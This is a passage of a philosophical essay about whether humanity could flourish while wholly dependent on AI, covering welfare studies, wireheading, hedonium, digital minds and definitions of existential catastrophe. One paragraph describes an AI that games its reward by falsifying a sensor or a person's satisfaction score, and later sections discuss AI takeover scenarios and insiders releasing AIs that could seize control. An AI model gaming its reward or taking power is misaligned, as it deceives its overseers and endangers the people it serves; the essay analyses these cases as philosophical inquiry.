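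Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides pay. It structures their day, brings them into contact with people outside the family, involves them in a purpose larger than their own, gives them status and an identity, and requires them to be active. People can find each of these elsewhere, but a job supplies all five at once, and because people need the money, they turn up even when they would rather not.

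### From unemployed to retired

An unemployed man who retires still has no job, no working day and no colleagues. On Jahoda's account, only his status has clearly changed, because nobody expects a pensioner to work. Hetschko and colleagues used yearly interviews with the same people, from a German survey covering 1984 to 2009, to compare about 2,100 people who retired from a job with 696 who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring.

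On a scale from 0 to 10, the average life satisfaction of people who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. Among people who were unemployed before retiring, it rose from 6.1 to 6.5, although their household incomes went up by only about 6%. After adjusting for health, income and other changes, Hetschko and colleagues put the gain at 0.2 to 0.3 points. It was larger among people who had not chosen when to retire, so it probably doesn't just reflect people retiring when they were ready. The researchers also cite British evidence that unemployed people are closer to employed people in life satisfaction when regional unemployment is higher.

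These findings suggest that much of the harm comes from breaking a social norm, not from idleness itself. In 2011, Hetschko and colleagues went further and held the norm "solely responsible" for the lasting loss. That claim is too strong because they did not directly measure how people structured their days or whom they met, and a pension also frees people from dealing with the employment office. In VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, they say only that loss of identity seems to be the major part of the long-term harm.

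The people who retired from jobs may be even more relevant to Omar, who had skilled work until AI took it over. About 31% of them became more satisfied, 31% became less satisfied, and the rest did not change. So on average, people who stop work at around sixty do not become less satisfied, at least if they have had a career.

### Work, or the same money

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, tested the value of work in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. The refugees had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and have no legal right to work in Bangladesh. The researchers studied 745 refugees aged 18 to 45, randomly assigning camp blocks to one of three groups. One group got part-time jobs, another got the same money without a job, and the third served as a comparison group.

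| Group | Weekly payment | What they did for it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 450 taka (about $5.30) | three days' work and a short survey |
| Cash | 450 taka | a short survey |
| Comparison | 50 taka | a short survey |

The job lasted eight weeks. Four times a day, workers recorded on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbors were doing, which took about two and a half hours each working day. The researchers told the workers that aid organizations needed the information to provide better services.

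Hussam and colleagues combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and three other measures into an index. Compared with the third group, work raised the index by 0.21 units, while cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Workers were also 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed. But life satisfaction rose clearly in both groups. As in Sweden, money seems to have improved people's judgments of their lives more than how they felt.

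After eight weeks, the researchers asked workers the lowest pay they would accept for another week of work, and the answers had real consequences. About two-thirds were willing to work for nothing. Of these, 77% would still work for nothing even if they could get 200 taka for an easier activity instead. So about half of all the workers would have given up more than a day's wages to keep working. The average refugee in the study had only 195 taka in savings.

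This is much better evidence for the value of work than a comparison of employed and unemployed people, because everyone started in the same position and the pay was equal. It also suggests that the norm is an incomplete explanation. Hardly anyone in the camps had a regular job, so lacking one can't have set people apart from their neighbors, yet work still helped. But the refugees had grown up in places where adults were expected to work. They had also lived through terrible violence, and 78% showed signs of depression at the start. An afternoon of work might do less for someone like Ruth, who has friends, hills to walk in and no such violence in her past.

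Workers came to feel more valuable to their families. The cash group brought home the same amount, but their self-worth rose less. The researchers found little sign that companionship or serving the community explained the difference, though the job didn't require workers to talk to anyone, so it was a weak test of companionship.

### What AI could replace

AI could replace the pay completely. People would probably still have social contact, since the unemployed Germans spent almost twice as long socializing as the employees did. An AI could organize choirs, classes and football leagues to give people's weeks some structure, but nobody would have to turn up. The Americans with a guaranteed income did not use their extra time for exercise or self-improvement, and the unemployed Germans watched an extra hour of television. A hedonist might reply that this did not worsen the Germans' moods.

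The effect of status is harder to predict. If people without jobs suffer because others expect them to have one, the problem should fade on its own once nobody works. But if they suffer because they contribute nothing to the people they love, abundance could make things worse. If Ruth feeds her family or pays for its medicine, it makes no difference, because the AI would have done it anyway.

Researchers designed the refugees' job for an experiment, and it still did people good. This suggests that AI could invent jobs for everyone as one solution, but the jobs might help only if people believed that somebody needed the results. A hedonist could accept a harmless lie about this, but a preference theorist could not if people want to be useful. Honest alternatives would have to rely on things people want specifically from each other, such as a grandmother's company.

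### How these people differ from a dependent humanity

Everyone in these studies lives in a world where humans still do the necessary work. Their situations differ from Ruth's in several ways that bias the comparison in different directions.

| Difference | Probable bias |
|---|---|
| Unemployed people live among people with jobs | makes dependence look worse, because they feel the stigma |
| The unemployed and the refugees are poor | makes it look worse, because AI would provide plenty |
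| Nearly all of them grew up expecting to work | makes it look worse for Ruth, but not for Omar |
| Unemployed people can still hope for a job | makes it look worse, if hope stops them from adapting |
| Lottery winners are richer than their neighbors | makes it look better, because not everyone can be ahead |
| Winners and many pensioners have kept their skills and could go back to work | makes it look better, because their leisure is a choice |
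| Other people can still run the farms and hospitals | makes it look better, because society has not lost the ability to look after itself |

Nobody knows how large any of these biases is, so counting the rows on each side can't settle the question. Still, the evidence makes it hard to claim that people must earn their living to be content. Pensioners are content enough, and lottery winners are more satisfied than they would have been without the money. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that people could be content without being useful to anyone. A pensioner may still look after her grandchildren so that her daughter can work. In Ruth's world she might not be needed even for that, because her daughter has no job and the AI is probably better at looking after children.

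## Wireheading and hedonium

A strict hedonist values grandchildren, jobs and hard games only for the pleasure they bring. If an AI could produce more pleasure without them, the hedonist seems to have no reason to keep them. The AI could do this through wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward system directly. More extremely, it could make hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Hedonists who defend contented dependence therefore need to explain why they wouldn't prefer wireheading or hedonium.

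### Where a hedonist could stop

Suppose AI spends a fixed amount of energy on Ruth over her 80 years. The table gives invented totals for five ways of using it.

| Use of the energy | Who has the pleasure | Net pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable care | Ruth | 340 |
| The same life, with a treatment that raises her mood | Ruth | 640 |
| Lifelong wireheading | Ruth | 1,600 |
| Digital minds as happy as Ruth | many other minds | 40,800 |
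| Hedonium | perhaps nobody we would recognize | 1,000,000 |

Few people would object to raising Ruth's mood. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) cites David Pearce's idea that people could live on "gradients of bliss". Ruth would still have friends, and some days would still be better than others, but even the worse days would feel good. *Wirehead Hedonism* criticizes people for reducing plans to abolish suffering to stereotypes such as soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and the criticism is fair for a treatment like this one.

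Wireheading would take away Ruth's friends and walks. A strict hedonist can object only if she would end up with less pleasure, perhaps because she got bored or neglected her health, and AI might prevent both. Ben Bramble has a better reason to object, because he thinks purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a life.

Replacing Ruth with digital minds is a different kind of change, because it benefits somebody else. Hedonism implies that we should create more happy beings only if it is combined with a further view such as totalism. A hedonist with a person-affecting view can therefore accept wireheading without accepting replacement.

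A totalist might still reject hedonium, which LessWrong describes as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss. Anyone who thinks Haydn's life is better than an oyster's, however long the oyster lives, could also think it better than any amount of hedonium. Bramble's view helps less here than it seems to, because even if unvarying bliss soon stops adding to a life, a totalist could make the blissful lives very short and create more of them.

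### Whether brain stimulation gives pleasure

In the 1950s, James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received electrical stimulation through an electrode in its brain. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, he and Peter Milner then let the rat trigger the stimulation itself, and it worked energetically to do so. Olds found that hungry rats would often ignore food to keep stimulating themselves, and he began to write about "pleasure centers in the brain".

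The psychiatrist Robert Heath later gave some of his patients buttons that controlled electrodes in their own brains. One of them, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old man whom Heath was trying to cure of depression and of his attraction to men. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed the button some 1,500 times in three hours and protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath said the stimulation gave B-19 pleasure, alertness and warmth. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who stimulated herself compulsively. Her doctors had implanted the electrode to treat chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations. According to the case report, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she often added short bursts at the highest setting, but these did not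 bring her to orgasm.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades collecting evidence that people who can't stop pressing a button are not necessarily getting great pleasure from it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) distinguishes "wanting", the pull that a reward exerts on behavior, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. Rats can't rate their pleasure, so he and his colleagues watched the rats' faces. Like human babies, rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape or shake their heads when they taste something bitter.

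| Change to the brain | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Rats: electrode in the hypothalamus | ate at least four times as much as normal | no more signs of enjoying sweetness, and some signs of disgust |
| Rats: loss of nearly all dopamine, a chemical messenger | no longer tried to eat | normal reactions to sweetness |
| Parkinson's patients: drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors | in 15% or more, compulsions such as gambling or shopping | apparently no greater pleasure |

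Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, conclude that most "pleasure electrodes" increased wanting without causing true pleasure. B-19 may have kept pressing because each press made him want the next one. Berridge told the BBC, for *The science of addiction*, that the electrodes made B-19 very sexually aroused, and arousal is at least partly wanting more.

B-19 may still have felt pleasure. As Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge, stimulation from an electrode could feel good without making sugar taste any better, and Heath did report pleasure. Olds left the question open in his last publication. But we can't tell from the number of presses, because an addict who no longer enjoys a drug may still take it constantly.

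Effective wireheading may still be possible. Berridge and Kringelbach's earlier review, *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being*, describes a few small "hedonic hotspots" in rats' brains where tiny injections of certain drugs make sweetness more enjoyable. Abnormal activity in the human brain can also cause bliss without any achievement or good news. *The Psychologist* describes a 23-year-old woman with epilepsy who felt intense bliss and well-being just before her seizures. Such states seem hard to produce on purpose. In *The origin of pleasant sensations*, Villard, Dary and colleagues reviewed 10,106 electrical stimulations in 329 epilepsy patients and found that only 13 caused pleasant sensations, while 111 caused negative emotions. The doctors were preparing for surgery and weren't looking for pleasure, so an AI that was looking for it might do much better.

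The difference between wanting and liking matters even without implanted electrodes. If an AI judged its success by how often Ruth came back for another story, it would be measuring how much she wanted the stories, and it could make her crave them without making her enjoy them. A hedonist should call that a failure, but a theorist who infers preferences from behavior would have to call it a success. Derek Parfit raised this problem with his imaginary addictive drug.

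AI researchers also use "wireheading" to mean an AI's tampering with its own reward signal. Suppose developers reward a robot whenever a sensor registers a clean room. If the robot gives the sensor a false reading and leaves the room dirty, it is wireheading in this sense, though it may feel nothing. An AI whose reward depended on Ruth's satisfaction score could do the same by falsifying the score, and would then have no reason to feed her. It could also raise the score by putting an electrode in her brain, which would be wireheading in both senses.

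### Pleasure per joule

Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" in a 2012 blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* He used it for the hardware that would produce the most units of pleasure, or hedons, per joule of energy, and he called the equivalent hardware for pain "dolorium". By default, he expected the two to be equally efficient.

Human experience suggests that pain is stronger than pleasure, but Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary explanation. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all chance of reproducing, whereas no single meal or mating does comparable good. Natural selection therefore favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure. Engineers would not have to copy this imbalance, and they could also leave out boredom and tolerance.

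Knutsson (2017) doubts that comparing pleasure and pain means anything until someone explains what a hedon is. He imagines asking whether a joule of energy could produce more units of fear or of pride, and points out that nobody knows what would count as a unit of either. One proposal is to define a hedon as the smallest difference in pleasure that someone can notice. But hardware that produced vast numbers of these tiny differences might not strike us as having more pleasure than a person.

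This objection is awkward for a hedonist who wants to avoid hedonium, because if pleasure doesn't come in units, Ruth can't be 60 units ahead of the surgeon. The hedonist could reply that we can roughly compare two human lives, as people do when they choose careers, without a scale that also covers unfamiliar hardware. That seems reasonable, but it would make the case for contented dependence less exact.

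### Digital minds and the share left for humans

Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into welfare a "super-beneficiary". They assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and argue that digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in many ways. One is that they might need fewer resources to stay alive. In their example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy for Ruth's 80 years would support 9,600 years of digital life. If those years were on average as pleasant as hers, they would contain 40,800 units of pleasure, 120 times as much as her life.

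*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate the claim that a single digital mind might gain more from a resource than any human could with the claim that many ordinary digital minds might collectively gain more. In the calculation about Ruth, no digital mind is happier than she is. Someone who denies that welfare adds up across lives could therefore reject the result, but would still have to address the case of a single mind that was happier than all of humanity.

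Welfarists who give up hedonism still face the problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers could give digital minds preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, the related word "utilitronium" can cover matter optimized for satisfied preferences as well as for pleasure. Digital minds might also do better by the standards of an objective list. They could sustain more and deeper friendships than people, and on Thomas Hurka's account of achievement, they could achieve more by carrying out more elaborate plans. An objective-list theorist who thinks Ruth should have been a surgeon may have to admit that a digital mind would benefit even more from the same resources.

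Shulman and Bostrom say that once such minds exist, a simple utilitarian view would require people to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if it was no longer useful. They don't recommend this. They compare three options: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the third option is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For most humans, it might be more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

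The agreement would be hard to maintain because humans would depend on beings that greatly outnumbered and outpaced them, and humans could not enforce their own share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, though they recognize that engineering a mind's preferences so that it consents may be wrong. If the arrangement held, people living on the 0.01% share could be content while remaining dependent.

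### A refutation or a conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a simpler case to argue that happiness is not the only thing of value. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would one day replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take them, even if they were far more fun than research. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it. He wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screen in a room that nobody entered, but he doesn't value enjoyment alone either. He says that becoming "a pleasure center in a vat" would waste humanity's potential.

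As with the experience machine, a hedonist can answer that the pill might still be better for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also says he cares whether people reach a good future by their own efforts, and he could care about this even if it made no difference to anyone's welfare. His case is therefore stronger against the view that only pleasure matters than against hedonism as a theory of welfare.

Some hedonists accept hedonium as a good outcome. They can fairly say that our reluctance is poor evidence against it, since we picture a gray paste and can't imagine what its bliss would be like. But the same ignorance makes it hard to be confident that hedonium would be good. We know what pleasure is like in creatures who remember, expect and pay attention, but nobody knows whether anything worth having would remain if engineers removed those abilities to save energy.

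### The charge against utilitarians in AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers on September 9, 2026, argues that many people in AI companies lean toward total utilitarianism, and that this view would favor replacing humans with AIs if AIs could be much happier. In the essay's scenario, the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians who think this would prevent too much future welfare might then release AIs that could take over, even at some risk of human extinction. The essay calls these utilitarians' influence an "insider threat" and recommends that the US government block it once AI research needs fewer human researchers.

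The philosophical part of the charge is mostly right, as Shulman and Bostrom's remark about letting humanity perish confirms. The essay's evidence about particular people is weaker. Much of it is marriages, a shared house and ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The essay also cites an estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, but the estimate comes from one researcher, Andrew Critch. And the essay concedes that possibly none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

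A utilitarian can answer that the split between humans and digital minds sacrifices almost nothing by utilitarian standards, so risking a conflict over the last 0.01% would be foolish. Shulman and Bostrom also recommend the split as a hedge against moral error. AI Frontiers replies that nobody can control outcomes so precisely, and that utilitarians who had to choose would almost certainly choose the AIs.

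But a utilitarian could have a further reason to protect humans, because digital minds might turn out to feel nothing. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this, and a 10% chance that surviving humans would discover the mistake and correct it. If a universe full of happy minds is worth 100 units, keeping humans gains 0.1 units on average and gives up about 0.01. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how reserving a small share for humans could add more value than it gives up. However, this reasoning favors people who can understand what has gone wrong and fix it. Ruth's generation, which couldn't run a power grid, would be little help in correcting such a mistake.

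AI Frontiers prefers a theory called Eigenism, under which people should give more weight to the welfare of those they are more closely connected to. This would protect humans from being outweighed by strangers in a distant data center, but perhaps not by the machines they live with. Shulman and Bostrom note that people may have closer social ties to an AI assistant than to a human on the other side of the world. Ruth's AI taught her, heals her and makes up stories for her, so she might reasonably feel closer to it than to most people.

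### Contented humans as a waste

A hedonist who is also a totalist can't simply say that contented dependence loses nothing. If the resources that give Ruth 340 units of pleasure could produce 40,800 in digital minds, using them for her gives up more than 99% of the possible welfare. Ruth may be better off than people today, but by the same arithmetic, keeping her is a large waste. The welfarist case avoids this result only because premise 5 excludes the best attainable future as a baseline, and a totalist has no obvious reason to exclude it.

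A person-affecting view gives the hedonist a reason, since digital minds that never exist don't miss anything. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and that the view no longer helps the hedonist once the digital minds exist. It also gives no reason against wireheading, which would give Ruth herself 1,600 units instead of 340. Hedonists who would still leave her with her friends and her walks could say that these are good for her apart from the pleasure they bring, but then the skills she never learned might have been good for her too.

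## Forgone future welfare and existential catastrophe

If AI could use Ruth's share of energy to give digital minds 120 times as much welfare, a totalist may have to call her contented society an existential catastrophe. Whether that is right depends partly on how we define "existential catastrophe" and partly on whether anything is lost when people who could have existed never do.

### Bostrom's four classes and Ord's desired dystopia

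Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe, which Greaves thinks is probably the most cited, covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Bostrom divides these catastrophes into four classes. He uses the idea of technological maturity, meaning close to the highest achievable level of productivity and control over nature.

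| Class | What happens | Does contented dependence belong here? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | humanity dies out before reaching maturity | no, as long as the care lasts |
| Permanent stagnation | humanity survives but never reaches maturity | only if AI never gets there either |
| Flawed realization | humanity reaches maturity in a dismal way that nobody can put right | only if the result is bad enough |
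| Subsequent ruination | humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them | only if people become dependent later, and the result is bad enough |

Contented dependence may not count as permanent stagnation, even though the people in it have stopped developing. Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI. If AI invents nearly everything worth inventing while Ruth plays games, her world reaches technological maturity without her help. It would be stagnant only if the AI kept people comfortable but never developed technology much beyond today's.

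We can, at least in principle, recognize stagnation without deciding what is valuable, but recognizing flawed realization requires a value judgment. One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realization is a civilization that has mature technology but achieves only a small fraction of the value it could have. Whether an AI that feeds, heals and entertains everyone has failed in this way depends on what else it should have done.

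In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) classifies existential catastrophes by what becomes locked in, which could be a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. According to the EA Forum, he divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depicts an enforced dystopia, which only some people want. Contented dependence would be a desired dystopia, which most people want, if it is a dystopia at all. So on Ord's scheme, a future can be an existential catastrophe even if people are satisfied with it.

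Whether a future of contented dependence on AI has "little or no value" depends on one's moral theory. One example on the EA Forum is a world where everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian might call that a dystopia, because the same resources could have supported far more happiness.

### Greaves's test

Greaves prefers a definition that doesn't sort futures into classes. Under her test, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes more than a certain fraction of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would remove. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is on the evidence. In symbols, slightly simplified, an event C is a catastrophe if:

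E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

Here E(V) is the expected value of the future before the event, E_C(V) is what it would be if C happened, and E_X(V) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately. The fraction α has to be large. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose the future is worth 100 and extinction 0. With α at 0.5, an event is a catastrophe if it leaves a future worth less than 50; with α at 0.9, the threshold is 10. An event that left a future worth 40 would therefore be a catastrophe only with α at 0.5.

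The test works poorly for gradual changes. If people slid into dependence through a hundred small conveniences, each removing 5% of the remaining value, no single step would come close to counting as a catastrophe, although together they would remove more than 99% of the original value. We can avoid this problem by treating the whole slide as one event. Greaves also discusses a version of the test that compares the objective chances at two dates, which suits gradual changes better.

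Greaves also considers a dictatorship that secretly can't be overthrown, and thinks the catastrophe happens when it takes power, not when people find out. Similarly, if people in 2150 tried to reopen a human-run hospital and discovered that nobody could learn to run one, any catastrophe would have happened decades earlier. Greaves would still count a dictatorship as a catastrophe if it had a 1% chance of falling, so a few hobbyists who might someday relearn engineering would not make much difference.

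### Three futures under totalism

Bostrom estimated that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it could hold 10¹⁶ more lives of about a century each. If civilization spread through space and ran minds on computers, he thought there could be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Suppose humanity is on course for this larger future, all the lives in it are equally good, and their total value is 100.

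In an Earthbound future, AI looks after a blissful human population for a billion years. If those lives are as good as the others, this future's value is 100 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁵², or 10⁻³⁴. Making each life a million times better would raise the value only to 10⁻²⁸. For a totalist, becoming dependent in this way is a catastrophe at either value of α.

For a totalist, losing the chance to spread through space would remove more than 90% of the expected value of humanity's future, provided that chance was above about one in 10³⁵. Humanity might never have spread anyway, but to avoid this conclusion a totalist would have to be almost unimaginably confident of that.

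In an expanding future, AI spreads through space and creates 10⁵² happy digital minds, while humans stay on Earth and live much as Ruth does. This future is worth 100, so nothing is lost. The humans account for about one part in 10³⁶ of the total, which would barely change if they were miserable or absent. Greaves says that even if AI that feels nothing takes over and humanity dies out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI goes on to create large numbers of other beings with high welfare.

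A handover to AI could even be the opposite of a catastrophe. Suppose humanity had only a 25% chance of reaching the expanding future, worth 400, and would otherwise get almost nothing. The expected value would be about 100, and a handover that made expansion certain would add about 300. Greaves uses Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that improves the future on this scale.

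The remaining future has no consciousness in it. In Bostrom's scenario, as described on the EA Forum, people hand everything over to AI agents or digital copies of themselves, none of which feel anything. This might happen because computers can't be conscious, or because competition eliminates consciousness when unfeeling machines are more efficient. The copies might insist that their lives were worth living, so this future could look like contented dependence from outside. To a hedonist, it is worth 0, the same as extinction. If some contented humans survived on Earth beside the machines, it would be worth as much as the Earthbound future.

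The choice of α doesn't affect any of these cases, but it would if we didn't know whether digital minds were conscious. If there were a 40% chance that they were, the expanding future would have an expected value of about 40. Choosing it over a future that was sure to contain conscious minds would be a catastrophe if α were 0.5, but not if it were 0.9.

### Other views about populations

Some welfarists care about people's average welfare, not the number of people. Suppose the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far had an average welfare of 40, and everyone in the future will have 80. If humanity goes extinct now, the average stays at 40, while a long future would raise it to almost 80. Extinction would therefore lower the average by almost 40 points compared with a long future, and this loss corresponds to 100 on Greaves's scale.

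The Earthbound future has 10¹⁶ people at a welfare level of 80, so many that past people barely affect the average. The overall average is 79.9996, which corresponds to about 99.999 on the scale. An average view therefore reverses the totalist's verdict on the same facts. It also implies, oddly, that if past people had averaged 85, adding trillions of contented people at 80 would be worse than extinction because it would lower the average.

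MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also describes critical-level views, on which a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some positive level. If the level were 50, each of Ruth's contemporaries would add 30. If it were 85, each would subtract 5, and a universe full of people as happy as Ruth would be an enormous disaster.

To apply a person-affecting view, we need to know who would have lived in the alternative. This raises the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a child a few months later, they would have had someone else. Large social changes affect who meets whom and when they have children. Parfit asked how many of us could claim we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

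Ruth almost certainly would not have been born if humanity had kept its skills, because her great-grandparents would have worked in different places and married other people. Her life is well worth living, so the events that made humanity dependent can't have made her worse off. The same is true of nearly everyone born long after the change.

We can't determine whether the handover harmed or benefited Ruth by comparing her 340 units of pleasure with the surgeon's 280, because the surgeon in a world that kept its skills would have been a different woman. Such a comparison makes sense only for choices made after Ruth's conception, such as whether her AI taught her anatomy or steered her away from it. Ruth could therefore still complain that her AI brought her up badly, even though the non-identity problem rules out her complaints about the original handover.

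Omar can still complain, because he was alive before the change. Suppose people alive at the time have an average of 40 years left, with four units of net pleasure a year. In an extinction, they would lose an average of 160 units each. With α at 0.5, contented dependence would be a catastrophe only if they lost more than 80 units each on average, and people who had lost half of their remaining pleasure would probably not be content.

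This makes the person-affecting verdict easy to reach, but the test may not measure much. Greaves uses extinction as a benchmark because she assumes it would be enormously bad, which she notes is less clear on a person-affecting view. If only people alive now count, a plague that killed most of them would be an existential catastrophe even if civilization recovered completely within a century. Anyone with such a view probably needs a different benchmark.

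Parfit proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. By this principle, if the handover leads to a generation with a welfare level of 80 instead of a different, equally large generation at 95, the outcome is worse, though nobody in the generation that lives has lost anything. The principle doesn't help us compare 10¹⁶ people with 10⁵², since the numbers differ.

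With the assumptions above, the verdicts are the same whether α is 0.5 or 0.9.

| Future | Totalism | Average view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented humans confined to Earth | 10⁻³⁴: catastrophe | 99.999: no catastrophe | about 100: no catastrophe |
| Happy digital minds across space, idle humans on Earth | 100: no catastrophe | 100: no catastrophe | about 100: no catastrophe |
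| Unconscious machines and no humans | 0: catastrophe | 0: catastrophe | catastrophe only if it happens to people alive now |

### Whether dependence is what makes it bad

Welfarists can therefore call contented dependence an existential catastrophe even if nobody in it is worse off. But a totalist who does so is objecting to the size of the population. If people stayed on Earth without AI, governed themselves, performed their own surgery and ran their own power grids, their future would also be worth 10⁻³⁴. By this standard, dependent humans in an expanding civilization would do vastly better than free and skilled humans who stayed on Earth.

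*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a misaligned AI takes power from humanity, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves humans as we conserve giant pandas. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe. A totalist should be worried by the lack of value elsewhere, more than by the humiliation of being kept like pandas. If the same AI had filled the galaxies with happy minds, the humans' situation would make little difference to total welfare. Anyone who thinks the humans would still have lost something terrible needs one of the objections from achievement, autonomy or meaning.

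Many people will think that any theory that condemns the Earthbound future must be wrong. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, would judge a peaceful paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years to be a catastrophe on a par with nuclear war. This is fair on the totalist figures, where the difference between the paradise and a nuclear war that ended humanity is 10⁻³⁴ of a point on a 100-point scale. A totalist would even have to prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of the expanding future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed paradise.

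One response is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, with little suffering and continuing scientific progress. It reports its authors' intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving this up and accepting a 99.9% risk of extinction to reach it. If value has a limit and a happy Earth comes close to it, the Earthbound future is not a catastrophe.

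Bad futures, however, don't seem to have such a limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times worse. Suppose good futures stop improving at the level of one happy solar system, while bad ones can keep getting worse across roughly 10²² star systems. Then even a one in 10²² chance of the worst future is enough to make humanity's survival bad in expectation. A welfarist who limits the value of good futures to defend Ruth's world may therefore have to conclude that extinction would be safer. This is a serious problem. A defender could reply that such tiny probabilities shouldn't decide anything, and this would also weaken the totalist's case against the Earthbound future.

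A future can be nearly worthless compared with the best possible one without life in it being bleak. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that measuring futures as fractions of the best possible one can make good worlds sound barren or hollow. Even without its harm and pain, our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Ruth's afternoons with her friends are just as pleasant whether or not anyone settles another galaxy.

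### How much a pleasant future can miss

MacAskill argues that a future can look wonderful and still lose most of its possible value, for reasons other than its size. People might adopt the wrong theory of welfare and fill the world either with blissful machines that have no friendships or with rich human lives that use up resources better spent on bliss. They might mistreat digital minds because their laws class them as property. They might also engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that everyone is highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances, which would leave them little reason to look for the mistake.

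MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, not their sum. Suppose we score contented dependence on five of them, with 1 as the best possible:

| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.9 |
| Freedom from suffering | 0.9 |
| Fair treatment of digital minds | 0.9 |
| Variety of ways of life | 0.9 |
| Achievement and understanding | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.74 |
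| Product | 0.07 |

This future is about three-quarters as good as it could be if we average the factors, but it misses 93% of the possible value if we multiply them. Multiplying is plausible for some factors, since severe chronic pain can ruin a life that is otherwise going well. But a hedonist would object to the row for achievement and understanding, because these are not a separate factor if only pleasure matters. Without that row, the product is 0.66. So the model can't show that dependence is bad unless we have already decided that what dependence removes is valuable.

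MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding near-term catastrophe, but that a surviving future will probably achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. If we use exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best. Suppose contented dependence would be worth 7% of the best. Humanity would then miss 93% of the value it could have had, but this would be nowhere near a catastrophe by Greaves's test, because it would remove only an eighth of the value we could expect.

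Defining catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, and potential as the best future still possible, would lead to the opposite verdict. Greaves rejects that reading because nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, so even a dictatorship with a slim chance of ending would leave potential intact. Her argument is convincing as a matter of definition. But it means that a future can be poor without being a catastrophe, if we were expecting a poor one anyway.

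MacAskill concludes that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter about as much as ensuring that it does. With the same figures, eliminating the 20% risk would gain only 2% of the best future's value, because the futures it saved would be worth so little. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%. He is less sure that people can do much to improve those futures.

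### If the care might fail

We have so far assumed that the AI's care lasts as long as Earth does. Nobody knows how likely it is to fail, but over long periods even a very small chance of failure each year makes an enormous difference. Suppose the care has a one in 10,000 chance each year of stopping for good, and that people who depend on it then die out. A dependent humanity would last 10,000 years on average. If people who had kept their skills could recover from 99 out of 100 such failures, they would last a million years on average. Becoming dependent would therefore remove 99% of humanity's expected future.

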